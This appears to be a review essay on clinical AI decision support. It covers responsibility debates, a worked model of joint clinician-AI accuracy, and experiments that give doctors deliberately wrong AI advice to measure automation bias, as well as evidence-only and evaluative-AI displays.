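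If a doctor must answer for what happens to the patient, it seems unfair, and perhaps unsafe, to give her a verdict she has no good way to check. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst on an ultrasound scan that the AI flags as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but if she overrides it, she must document and defend her decision, and she is open to blame if the AI turns out to be right. The paper argues that regulators have made clinicians answerable for systems they can't inspect, which moves responsibility from developers to doctors. If developers or hospitals had to answer for the AI's errors instead, this argument for keeping the judgement with the doctor would lose much of its force. But in a survey by the physician network Sermo, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash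 over who should make clinical decisions*, 99 per cent of doctors wanted to keep final authority and none thought AI should manage routine decisions unsupervised. The survey helps show what hospitals can introduce without resistance from doctors, but it is weak evidence of what is best for patients.

The last argument for leaving the judgement to clinicians is that forming their own judgements keeps them able to do so. They need that ability when the software is down or a patient is unlike any in its data, and to notice when the software starts to go wrong. Emanuel and colleagues argue instead that if clinicians' skills are going to fade anyway, their supervision becomes less useful every year. Which side is right depends on whether a practised doctor would catch the kinds of errors the AI still makes.

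### A model of joint accuracy

A small calculation shows how several of these arguments interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *h* be the clinician's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's. When the clinician is wrong and the AI is right, she takes its advice with chance *s*. When she is right and the AI is wrong, she takes its advice with chance *d*. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases she gets wrong than on the others, then

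joint accuracy = h + a(1 − h)s − (1 − a)hd

The first term is what she would score alone. The second adds the mistakes that good advice corrects, and the third subtracts the right answers that bad advice destroys. Take 400 patients, with *h* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.9:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 270 | 30 |
| Clinician wrong | 90 | 10 |

Advice can change the result only for the 90 patients whom the AI alone gets right and the 30 whom the clinician alone gets right. With *s* = 0.6 she corrects herself on 54 of the 90, and with *d* = 0.3 she gives up a right answer on 9 of the 30. Her score rises from 300 (0.75) to 345 (about 0.86), a large improvement but still below the 0.9 the AI would have scored alone.

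The pair loses more from the 36 patients for whom she turned down good advice than from the AI's mistakes that she accepted. Even if she resisted all of those mistakes (*d* = 0), the pair would reach only 0.885. With *d* at 0.3, she would have to accept right advice more than about 77 per cent of the time for the pair to beat the AI.

With a worse AI (*a* = 0.6), the AI is right about 60 of the patients she gets wrong, and wrong about 120 of those she gets right. Its good advice corrects 36 of her errors but its bad advice causes 36 new ones, so the pair scores 0.75, the same as she does alone. With these habits, the pair is more accurate than either member alone only when the AI's accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.84. Below that range she would do better alone, and above it the AI would.

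If the clinician always defers to the AI, *s* = *d* = 1, and the formula becomes h + a(1 − h) − (1 − a)h, which simplifies to *a*, the AI's accuracy. Her own accuracy then has no effect on the result, and the hospital is paying her only to sign off on the AI's answer.

Trust tends to move *s* and *d* together. Suppose training makes the clinician more willing to accept advice of any kind, raising *s* to 0.9 and *d* to 0.6. With the better AI, the pair's score rises to about 0.91, slightly above the AI's own. With the worse one, it falls to about 0.71, below what she scores alone. The same course on "trusting AI" would therefore help or harm depending on which AI the hospital uses. Losing skill lowers *h*. If it falls from 0.75 to 0.65 without the training, the pair's score with the better AI drops from 0.86 to 0.82.

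The assumption most likely to fail is that the clinician's errors and the AI's are independent. Both find unusual cases hard, and a smoker with chest pain and raised troponin could lead both to wrongly diagnose a heart attack. Suppose the clinician's accuracy is still 0.75 and the AI's 0.9, but 30 of the AI's 40 errors fall on patients the clinician also gets wrong, rather than the 10 expected under independence. The pair's score falls only from 0.86 to 0.85, but the most a clinician could achieve by always knowing which judgement was right falls from 0.975 to 0.925. An AI that fails on different patients from the clinician can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that fails on the same patients.

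An AI-first design may itself create shared errors. In the model, the clinician has an answer before the advice arrives. But if the AI's diagnosis of a heart attack is already on the screen when she starts thinking, she never forms the answer she would have given alone, so nobody can count how often the advice changed it.

People can also disagree about whether the same result is good, depending on what they compare it with. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 article in which Rodman and Zwaan propose judging clinician and AI as a pair, by whether the pair does better than human reasoning alone. A score of 0.86 passes that test easily but falls short of complementarity, because the AI alone would have scored 0.9.

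### What pooled experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with 370 results, comparing people, AI and the two together. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise its main finding as being that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. Adding the AI helped when people alone outperformed it, but adding the person hurt when the AI alone was better.

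The model produces roughly this pattern when *s* and *d* stay fixed and *a* rises, so doctors' pride isn't needed to explain it. Only a minority of the experiments, at least 20 by Medical Economics' count, were medical. But the same article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone or the better of the two.

Emanuel and colleagues read these findings as a case against keeping the doctor in the loop, and the findings do support that view for tasks where the AI is clearly better. But they don't show that AI support makes doctors worse. A doctor using AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do far better than she would by herself, as in the example with 0.86. Where law or custom requires a clinician to decide, the relevant comparison is with the doctor alone.

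The experiments also treat advice as something a clinician either accepts or rejects. Sivaraman and colleagues object that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, and that wrong advice can prompt a test that helps the patient. Suppose the AI's diagnosis for the man with chest pain is a heart attack. His doctor doubts it and orders an ultrasound scan of the heart, which shows a strained right side, suggesting a clot in the lungs. An experiment that recorded only whether she accepted the AI's diagnosis would miss that the wrong diagnosis led to a useful scan.

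## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

In the model of joint accuracy, a clinician's gain from an AI depends on how often she accepts correct advice when her own answer is wrong, and how often she abandons a correct answer for wrong advice. The second is hard to measure in ordinary use. If a system errs on one patient in 20, a doctor has to see 400 patients to encounter about 20 errors, and someone then has to identify them. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the wrong advice themselves.

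### How a planted-error experiment works

In these experiments, researchers start with cases whose answers they know, usually medical images or vignettes (written patient cases). They attach advice to each case, make some of it wrong on purpose, and tell participants that an AI produced it, though sometimes no working AI was involved. Participants answer every case without knowing which advice is wrong. The researchers then compare participants' accuracy on the wrong-advice cases with their accuracy under another condition.

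How much harm wrong advice appears to do depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly with right advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. If they would have diagnosed 75 per cent correctly with no advice, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 35 points. If they would have managed only 50 per cent, it lowered their accuracy by 10 points, and the other 30 points are help they missed. The gap between right and wrong advice is 40 points in both cases. To separate harm from missed help, a study needs a group that gets no advice, or an unaided answer from each participant before the advice appears. To find out whether people trust machines too much, rather than advice in general, it also needs to present the same wrong advice under a human's name.

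### What wrong advice does to accuracy

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image appeared with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

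Sánchez (2026) breaks down the results by experience in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers.

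More experienced readers therefore did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but hardly any better when it was right. Every group misread nearly a fifth of the images that came with a correct suggestion. Over the 40 test images, these rates work out at about 62 per cent correct for the inexperienced readers and 71 per cent for the very experienced, compared with 70 per cent for someone who copied every suggestion.

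The fall from 80 to 20 per cent overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because the higher figure comes from images shown with the correct grade. An inexperienced radiologist would presumably have scored below 80 per cent with no suggestion at all, but we can't tell from this design how far below.

Another mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews does have an unaided baseline, though with only ten readers. These screening staff from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without an AI's prompts. On examinations containing cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. When the AI marked nothing, the readers missed cancers that they would probably have found alone, an error of omission that a silent checker might also cause. Because the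 same readers interpreted the same images with and without the AI, the drop can't be explained by the AI merely failing to help.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe an experiment they ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the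 evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the planted errors.

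These averages include the three vignettes with unaltered advice. If the physicians in the second group did as well on those as the first group did overall, they must have scored about 62 per cent on the three with wrong advice, and still put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of those cases. So wrong advice lowered performance on the affected cases by much more than the gap between the two groups' averages suggests.

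The trial is often used in arguments about training, but it supports them less than it seems to. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. It does show that physicians were still quite prone to error after 20 hours of instruction. Qazi's team has since tried adding a nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

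#### Harm and missed help

The larger problem is that the comparison group received good advice from ChatGPT-4o, and no group worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit that good advice would have brought, and the trial cannot separate the two.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an earlier experiment, gives some idea of how the gap might divide between harm and missed help. Clinicians chose antidepressants with no recommendation, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and their accuracy was 35.7, 38.4 and 29.9 per cent respectively. Of the 8.5 points between correct and incorrect advice, 5.8 were harm and 2.7 were missed help, though the missed help was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is no strong reason to expect Qazi's gap to divide in the same proportions,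 but if it did, nine or ten of its 14 points would be harm. A language model may well be more useful for diagnosing a vignette than that tool was for picking an antidepressant, in which case more of the gap is missed help.

In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. When the output was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13 points in everyday cases.

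Together with the eye-tracking study, this is reasonable evidence that wrong advice does harm rather than just failing to help. How much harm it does seems to vary enormously with the task.

### Whether clinicians defer or merely agree

Qazi and colleagues describe their finding as "voluntary deference to flawed AI output". Both "deference" and "automation bias" describe how people reached their answers, which can't be inferred from a wrong final answer alone. The physician might have made the same mistake unaided, or she might have weighed the model's reasons and found them convincing, which would be poor judgement rather than deference.

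To separate these cases, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recorded this for 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years in the field, and most were recruited through an email to members of the German professional association. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw the AI's rating on a slider beside their own and could change their answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was 80 per cent accurate, and had set it to misclassify five of the 24 images.

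That produced 5,352 decisions, which fall into four groups by who was right at the start:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right at first | 2,853 | 569 |
| Dermatologist wrong at first | 1,384 | 546 |

The AI gave 1,115 wrong ratings, and the dermatologist's final answer was also wrong in 625 of those cases (56 per cent). In 543 of the 625, the dermatologist had already been wrong before the AI's rating appeared. The wrong advice turned the other 82 answers from right to wrong, which is about 7 per cent of the times it was given. An experiment that recorded only final answers would show just the 56 per cent, and a reader would naturally blame the AI for all of it.

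*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial in which physicians ended up with the AI's wrong diagnosis in 56.9 per cent of the cases where they could see it and 40.4 per cent of those where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, it implies that most of the agreement with the AI's errors would have happened anyway, because doctors and software tend to go wrong on the same patients.

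The Pakistani trial still found an effect. It assigned physicians to the two groups at random, so the difference in their scores has to come from the advice. But the trial can't show that physicians stopped using their own judgement. A physician persuaded by a fluent but mistaken argument would get the same score as one who copied the answer without reading it. The two would need different remedies, because slowing physicians down helps only if they hadn't been thinking.

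#### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

The German study is also the best evidence that doctors don't simply follow the AI's advice. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they changed to the wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14 per cent). In the earlier model, this means *s* was 0.10 and *d* was 0.14.

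On those figures, the dermatologists were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice than a wrong answer after right advice. They gained from the AI only because it was right much more often than wrong. Their accuracy rose one percentage point, to about 65 per cent, while the AI alone scored 79. They abandoned 82 right answers, far fewer than the 1,245 errors they kept despite right advice.

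Some of this stubbornness may come from the measurement. On average, participants moved their slider about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. A dermatologist who began at 30 and saw the AI at 83 would typically have ended at about 35, which is still on the benign side. Counting right and wrong answers would miss this shift. The scoring also treated everything from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who was openly undecided between benign and malignant counted as mistaken. Participants had also just committed to a number, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

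Other specialists have changed their minds much more readily. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used a working model and planted no errors in its answers. Clinicians viewing eardrum images initially disagreed with the model in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its answer in 395 of these, and were right to do so in 379. In the 104 cases where they did not accept its answer, their final diagnosis was correct only 33 times. Over the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Professors of otology accepted the model's answer in 66 per cent of disagreements and senior residents in 84 per cent.

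The rate at which clinicians switch to an AI's answer can range from a tenth to four-fifths, depending on who they are, what they are looking at and how good the AI is. A single experiment can't establish a general figure for how much clinicians over-rely on AI, and there probably isn't one.

### When the wrong advice comes from a person

Doctors also get wrong advice from colleagues. If that advice misleads them just as much, the harm in these experiments is less specific to machines than the term "automation bias" implies.

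In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same advice but attributed it to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. Sánchez reports that wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label. The experiment had only eight cases, and most of the physicians were early in their careers, when people probably rely on advice of any kind.

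A randomised study from October 2026 tested more senior doctors. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. The study measured the effect of the source label, so it doesn't show how well these doctors could tell good advice from bad.

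Together, the two experiments pose a problem for both sides of the debate. People who worry about automation bias expect doctors to follow a machine where they would question a colleague, but the physicians in these experiments didn't. Emanuel and colleagues' case for letting the AI decide alone relies partly on algorithmic aversion, which the faculty members didn't show either. Küper's dermatologists may have shown it, but they weren't offered the same ratings from a human colleague, which they might also have ignored.

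There is reason to worry more about bad advice from AI than from a colleague, even if each piece of it is no more persuasive. A doctor asks a colleague about a few difficult patients, and can ask how sure the colleague is and whether she noticed the knee operation. A hospital's software may comment on every patient, and if it handles one kind of case badly, it will do so for every doctor who uses it.

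### Whether clinicians learn from the AI's mistakes

People may follow wrong advice only until they discover that it is unreliable. Two studies from 2026 gave participants the information they needed to discover this.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and a recommendation written with a language model, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each recommendation, participants learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost ten points. The first four recommendations were right, the next two were wrong, and the rest were a mix.

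| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations (680) | 568 | 112 |
| Wrong recommendations (748) | 374 | 374 |

The participants accepted exactly half of the wrong recommendations, but overall they distinguished good advice from bad well enough to do clearly better than if they had accepted or rejected every recommendation. They made the right decision 942 times out of 1,428, or 66 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for accepting everything and 52 per cent for rejecting everything.

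One of the study's two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted the 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding these raises the overall score only slightly, to 67 per cent, but lowers the share of correct recommendations that participants rejected from 16 to 13 per cent.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each recommendation before they learned whether it was correct. They rated the wrong ones about three-quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Both figures are averages over different people and cases, so they don't establish that any individual distrusted a recommendation and then accepted it.

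Participants seem to have learned less from the feedback than one might expect. Average trust fell from 5.0 at the start to 3.2 at the end in one set of cases, and hardly fell in the other. Only 28 of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong recommendation they saw, a lower rate than for wrong recommendations overall. The later ones may have been more plausible. But participants who had been corrected repeatedly were not treating the AI as a source that was wrong more often than right.

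This study can't show whether the AI made anyone's diagnoses worse, because nobody answered a case without it and nurses don't ordinarily make primary care diagnoses by themselves. If the participants would have got half of the cases right alone, even advice this bad might have done them no harm.

#### A label that the outcomes contradicted

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested a subtler kind of learning, in which physicians could discover errors only from their patients' outcomes. Their two experiments included 223 physicians in total, coincidentally the same number as Küper's separate group of dermatologists. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and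 then saw whether the patient recovered.

The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "high" patients and 56 per cent of the "low" ones. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They rated it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

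The average physician mistakenly withheld the drug from about 13 of the "low" patients (44 per cent). About nine of those 13 would have recovered with the drug, compared with two or three without it.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78 per cent of the "high" patients and 37 per cent of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both.

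A physician who believes the label gives the drug to about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, as in the first experiment. At a 70 per cent recovery rate, she sees about 19 treated "high" patients get better and only 12 "low" ones. If she remembers the recoveries but forgets how many patients she treated, the AI appears to have been right, but the difference arose because she followed its advice and treated more "high" patients. The same could happen on a ward where doctors give more treatment to patients the software favours, and it would be harder to notice because nobody has fixed the recovery rates in advance.

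The AI didn't cause all of the error, since even without AI, people who see many patients take a drug and recover tend to conclude that the drug works. The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show that the AI caused the physicians to believe in a useless drug. It can show only that the labels caused the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient.

Vinas and colleagues also concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the patients, and doctors learn to work within official classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That is a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after 60 patients, when they had seen all the recoveries for themselves. The physicians' general attitudes to AI, measured in the first experiment, made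 no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug.

### How far the results carry over to practice

The experiments differ so much in set-up that their headline percentages are not comparable with one another.

| Study | Wrong advice | What participants knew about the AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images | Ten right suggestions beforehand | Right advice |
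| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 vignettes | General training in judging AI output | Right advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 vignettes | Verdict on its advice after every case | Right advice |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 images | Stated accuracy of 80 per cent | Own first answer |
| Vinas and colleagues | Labels unrelated to recovery | Outcome for every patient | True recovery rates |

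#### Error rates

Most of these advisers are far less accurate than any a hospital would knowingly buy. Researchers have a good reason to use them, since an experiment with 20 cases and a 95 per cent accurate AI would yield only one AI error per participant. But the high error rate changes what the totals mean. Choudhury's participants accepted 84 per cent of right advice and rejected half of the wrong advice. If they kept those habits with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would make the right decision in about 82 per cent of cases. They would lose 2.5 percentage points by accepting bad advice and nearly 16 by rejecting good advice. With these habits, their judgement would improve on accepting everything only if the AI were right less than about 75 per cent of the time.

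Clinicians using an AI that was nearly always right would accept more of its good advice and probably more of its bad advice. A radiologist who has agreed with the software on 300 images in a row may look less carefully at the 301st than a participant in an experiment where a third of the suggestions are wrong. A high error rate could therefore understate the danger of each error, even while it exaggerates the total harm. These experiments can't show which effect is larger, because none of them varied only the error rate.

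At least one real system has given worse advice than any experiment in the table. Sánchez, who criticises the mammography experiment for an error rate far above that of systems in clinical use, also describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then found that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

#### Who took part

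Two of the studies recruited through paid online panels. Choudhury's participants reported their own profession, and nobody checked their licences. Of the 113 people who began, 68 were included in the analysis. The panel company did not supply enough information to tell how many of the rest were ineligible and how many had left answers blank. Vinas and colleagues used a panel's filter for doctors and then asked participants twice more whether they were doctors. These questions would only stop impostors who answered carelessly.

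Any panel members who clicked at random to collect their fee would have accepted about half of the wrong advice and rejected about half of the right advice. Choudhury's participants as a whole accepted exactly half of the wrong advice, so random clickers would have left that figure unchanged and raised only the share of right advice rejected. Real nurses may therefore be better at recognising right advice than the 16 per cent suggests, but random clicking doesn't make them look worse at rejecting wrong advice. Neither Qazi's study nor Küper's has this problem, because Qazi's physicians were registered with Pakistan's medical council, and Küper's dermatologists were recruited through their professional association and weren't paid. A smaller problem with Qazi's study is that its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44.

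#### Patients on paper

The participants in all these experiments knew that no patient could be hurt, so they had less reason to be careful than a doctor with a real patient. That doctor can also get more information. She can examine the man with chest pain again, ask about his leg, order a scan or ring a colleague. A vignette offers only a few lines of text and the AI's opinion, so the opinion carries more weight. But Qazi's physicians had roughly 12 uninterrupted minutes to think about each case, which few doctors in an emergency department get.

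There is some evidence that clinicians also follow wrong advice outside the laboratory, though it involves a much older technology than language models. *Black Box Warning*, a commentary on the use of language models in infectious diseases, cites a study of ECG machines that had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in about a tenth, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. That rate of acceptance is well below the half that Choudhury found and well above the 7 per cent of wrong ratings that led Küper's dermatologists away from a right answer.

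## Experiments that withhold the recommendation or add something to it

One possible way to keep bad advice from misleading clinicians is to show them the evidence without a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American hospital systems, all trained in trauma care.

### Trauma care with and without a recommendation

Each participant worked through 12 vignettes based on injured children treated at one hospital. The researchers chose cases in which the need for treatment was borderline. A recorded voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings in about a minute and a half, and the participant had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended. The two main questions were whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure.

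Three of the vignettes had no AI. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display added risk estimates and a recommendation on each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. They excluded one person who had trouble with the videos, which left 816 decisions.

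| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an odds ratio of 1.80 would raise someone who is right 55 per cent of the time to about 69 per cent. Only the first comparison was statistically significant. Information alone may still have helped as much as the recommendation did, because its interval runs up to 1.98. The study also had only half as many decisions to test this with.

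There is also reason to doubt that the recommendations produced the gain. They came last, and in 134 of the 408 decisions that had one, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Among the answers that participants settled on while the voice was still speaking, 64 per cent were right with the recommendation display, compared with 55 per cent with the information display and 56 per cent with no AI. At that stage, the recommendation and information displays were still identical. Some of the difference arises because early mistakes that participants corrected after the recommendation are not counted among the early answers, but there were only 16 of these. The rest may be chance, a difference between the cases, or extra care from people who knew that a recommendation was coming.

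A follow-up analysis found no significant difference in participants' performance between right and wrong advice. If they had been following the advice, they should have done better when it was right. Wrong advice also did little harm. Participants gave 34 wrong answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, but they had chosen 26 of them before it appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer only twice.

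A recommendation that arrives late seems fairly safe, at least with experienced people who have already decided. The experiment can't show what the same recommendation would have done at the start of the case, and it is weak evidence against information-only support. One of its two standards of correctness is also debatable, because the right answer for neurosurgery was whatever the hospital had done.

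Information can mislead too. Participants worried less about the summary than about the recommendations, and one surgical resident thought the summary should be "pretty objective". Another pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding. The display also showed only what the team had already collected. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that showing what was missing might have made people consider waiting for more information. For the man with chest pain, a blank beside "recent surgery" might be more useful than a summary of his smoking and troponin.

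### Putting numbers on the evidence

Mastrianni's display left clinicians to judge for themselves how much each finding mattered. Tim Miller's evaluative AI can go further and score each finding for or against a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates the score like this:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding, if the diagnosis is true) ÷ P(finding, if it is false) ]

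A finding that is more common with the diagnosis than without it gets a positive score and counts in favour. A finding that is less common gets a negative score and counts against, and one that is equally common either way scores zero. Some invented figures for pulmonary embolism in people with chest pain show how this works:

| Finding | With embolism | Without embolism | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
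|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent operation | 20% | 4% | 5 | +1.61 |
| Low oxygen, clear lungs | 40% | 10% | 4 | +1.39 |
| No leg swelling | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The weights add up to +2.71. If 5 per cent of people with chest pain have an embolism, the odds before anyone looks at the findings are 1 to 19, and the log of those odds is −2.94. Adding 2.71 gives −0.23, which is a probability of about 44 per cent. Three ordinary findings have made an unlikely diagnosis too likely to ignore, and the doctor can see which of them raised the probability most.

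Adding the weights is valid only if the findings are independent of one another, both among people with the diagnosis and among people without it. They often aren't. For example, a fast pulse and low oxygen tend to occur in the same very sick patients, so a program that added both weights would count some of the evidence twice. Each score also compares one diagnosis with all the others combined. Most people with chest pain have neither an embolism nor a heart attack, so a raised troponin can count in favour of both, even though it doesn't help distinguish them. A doctor deciding between the two has to compare their scores herself.

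If every diagnosis starts out equally likely, users can work out a withheld recommendation by adding up the scores, because the diagnosis with the highest total is the one the model would have recommended. Le and colleagues, however, expect people to give some findings less weight than the model does, or none, as a dermatologist would if the software treated dense hair in a photograph as evidence about a mole.

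#### A test on house prices

Le and colleagues tried the method on 302 members of the public, recruited online in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, given six facts such as its age and location. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction.

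| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

For the two groups that saw no prediction, "reliance" means only that their answers agreed with it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The third group's score was significantly better than the others', but all three were poor. For comparison, someone who gave every answer a 50 per cent chance of being right would score 0.25.

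Showing the evidence on every price reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points but raised under-reliance by about 7. That trade-off is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time, but becomes less so as the model improves. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would gain at most 2 percentage points in accuracy from following fewer wrong predictions and lose about 6 from following fewer correct ones. Showing the evidence could produce more correct answers than showing the recommendation only if the model's accuracy were below about 76 per cent.

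The second group did badly because people found it hard to use evidence without knowing what it was evidence for. Explanations that omitted the recommendation were more successful in an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina on choosing nutritious food. Le and colleagues suggest that the link between explanation and answer was easier to see in that task.

Another 95 people were asked to explain their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on every price used it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had about equally good support. But for one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and this led every participant to choose medium, although the display made no recommendation and the true price was high.

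#### From houses to patients

The participants in this experiment were laypeople using a deliberately unreliable model, and the research group included the person who proposed the idea. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that giving participants evidence for and against did not improve their decisions. They also took longer, and many engaged with the evidence only superficially. Le's participants had not taken longer, so the two experiments' results differ on time as well as decision quality.

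So far, researchers have done more to build medical software around the idea than to test it on doctors. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes a skin cancer tool that lets the user pick one of seven diagnoses and see which features of the image count for and against it. With only eight features, the tool classified the 140 test images about as well as the network it came from. In one version, though, the features have no names, so a doctor would have to work out what each one represents from the marked patches of the image. The group left evaluation by specialists for later.

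Mastrianni's experiment did involve clinicians, and her team considered a layout that showed the findings for an intervention alongside those against it. Several of the physicians they interviewed preferred a layout that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, and the team used that for the final display. The experiment therefore tested information-only support, not evaluative AI in Miller's sense. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which draws requirements for such tools from a clinical case study, accepts that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. An experiment with clinicians would need to test whether doctors would make the effort to weigh the evidence, and whether they would make better decisions as a result.

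### Explanations

The more common approach is to keep the recommendation and add reasons for it. Language models have made this much easier because they can write a fluent paragraph defending any diagnosis.

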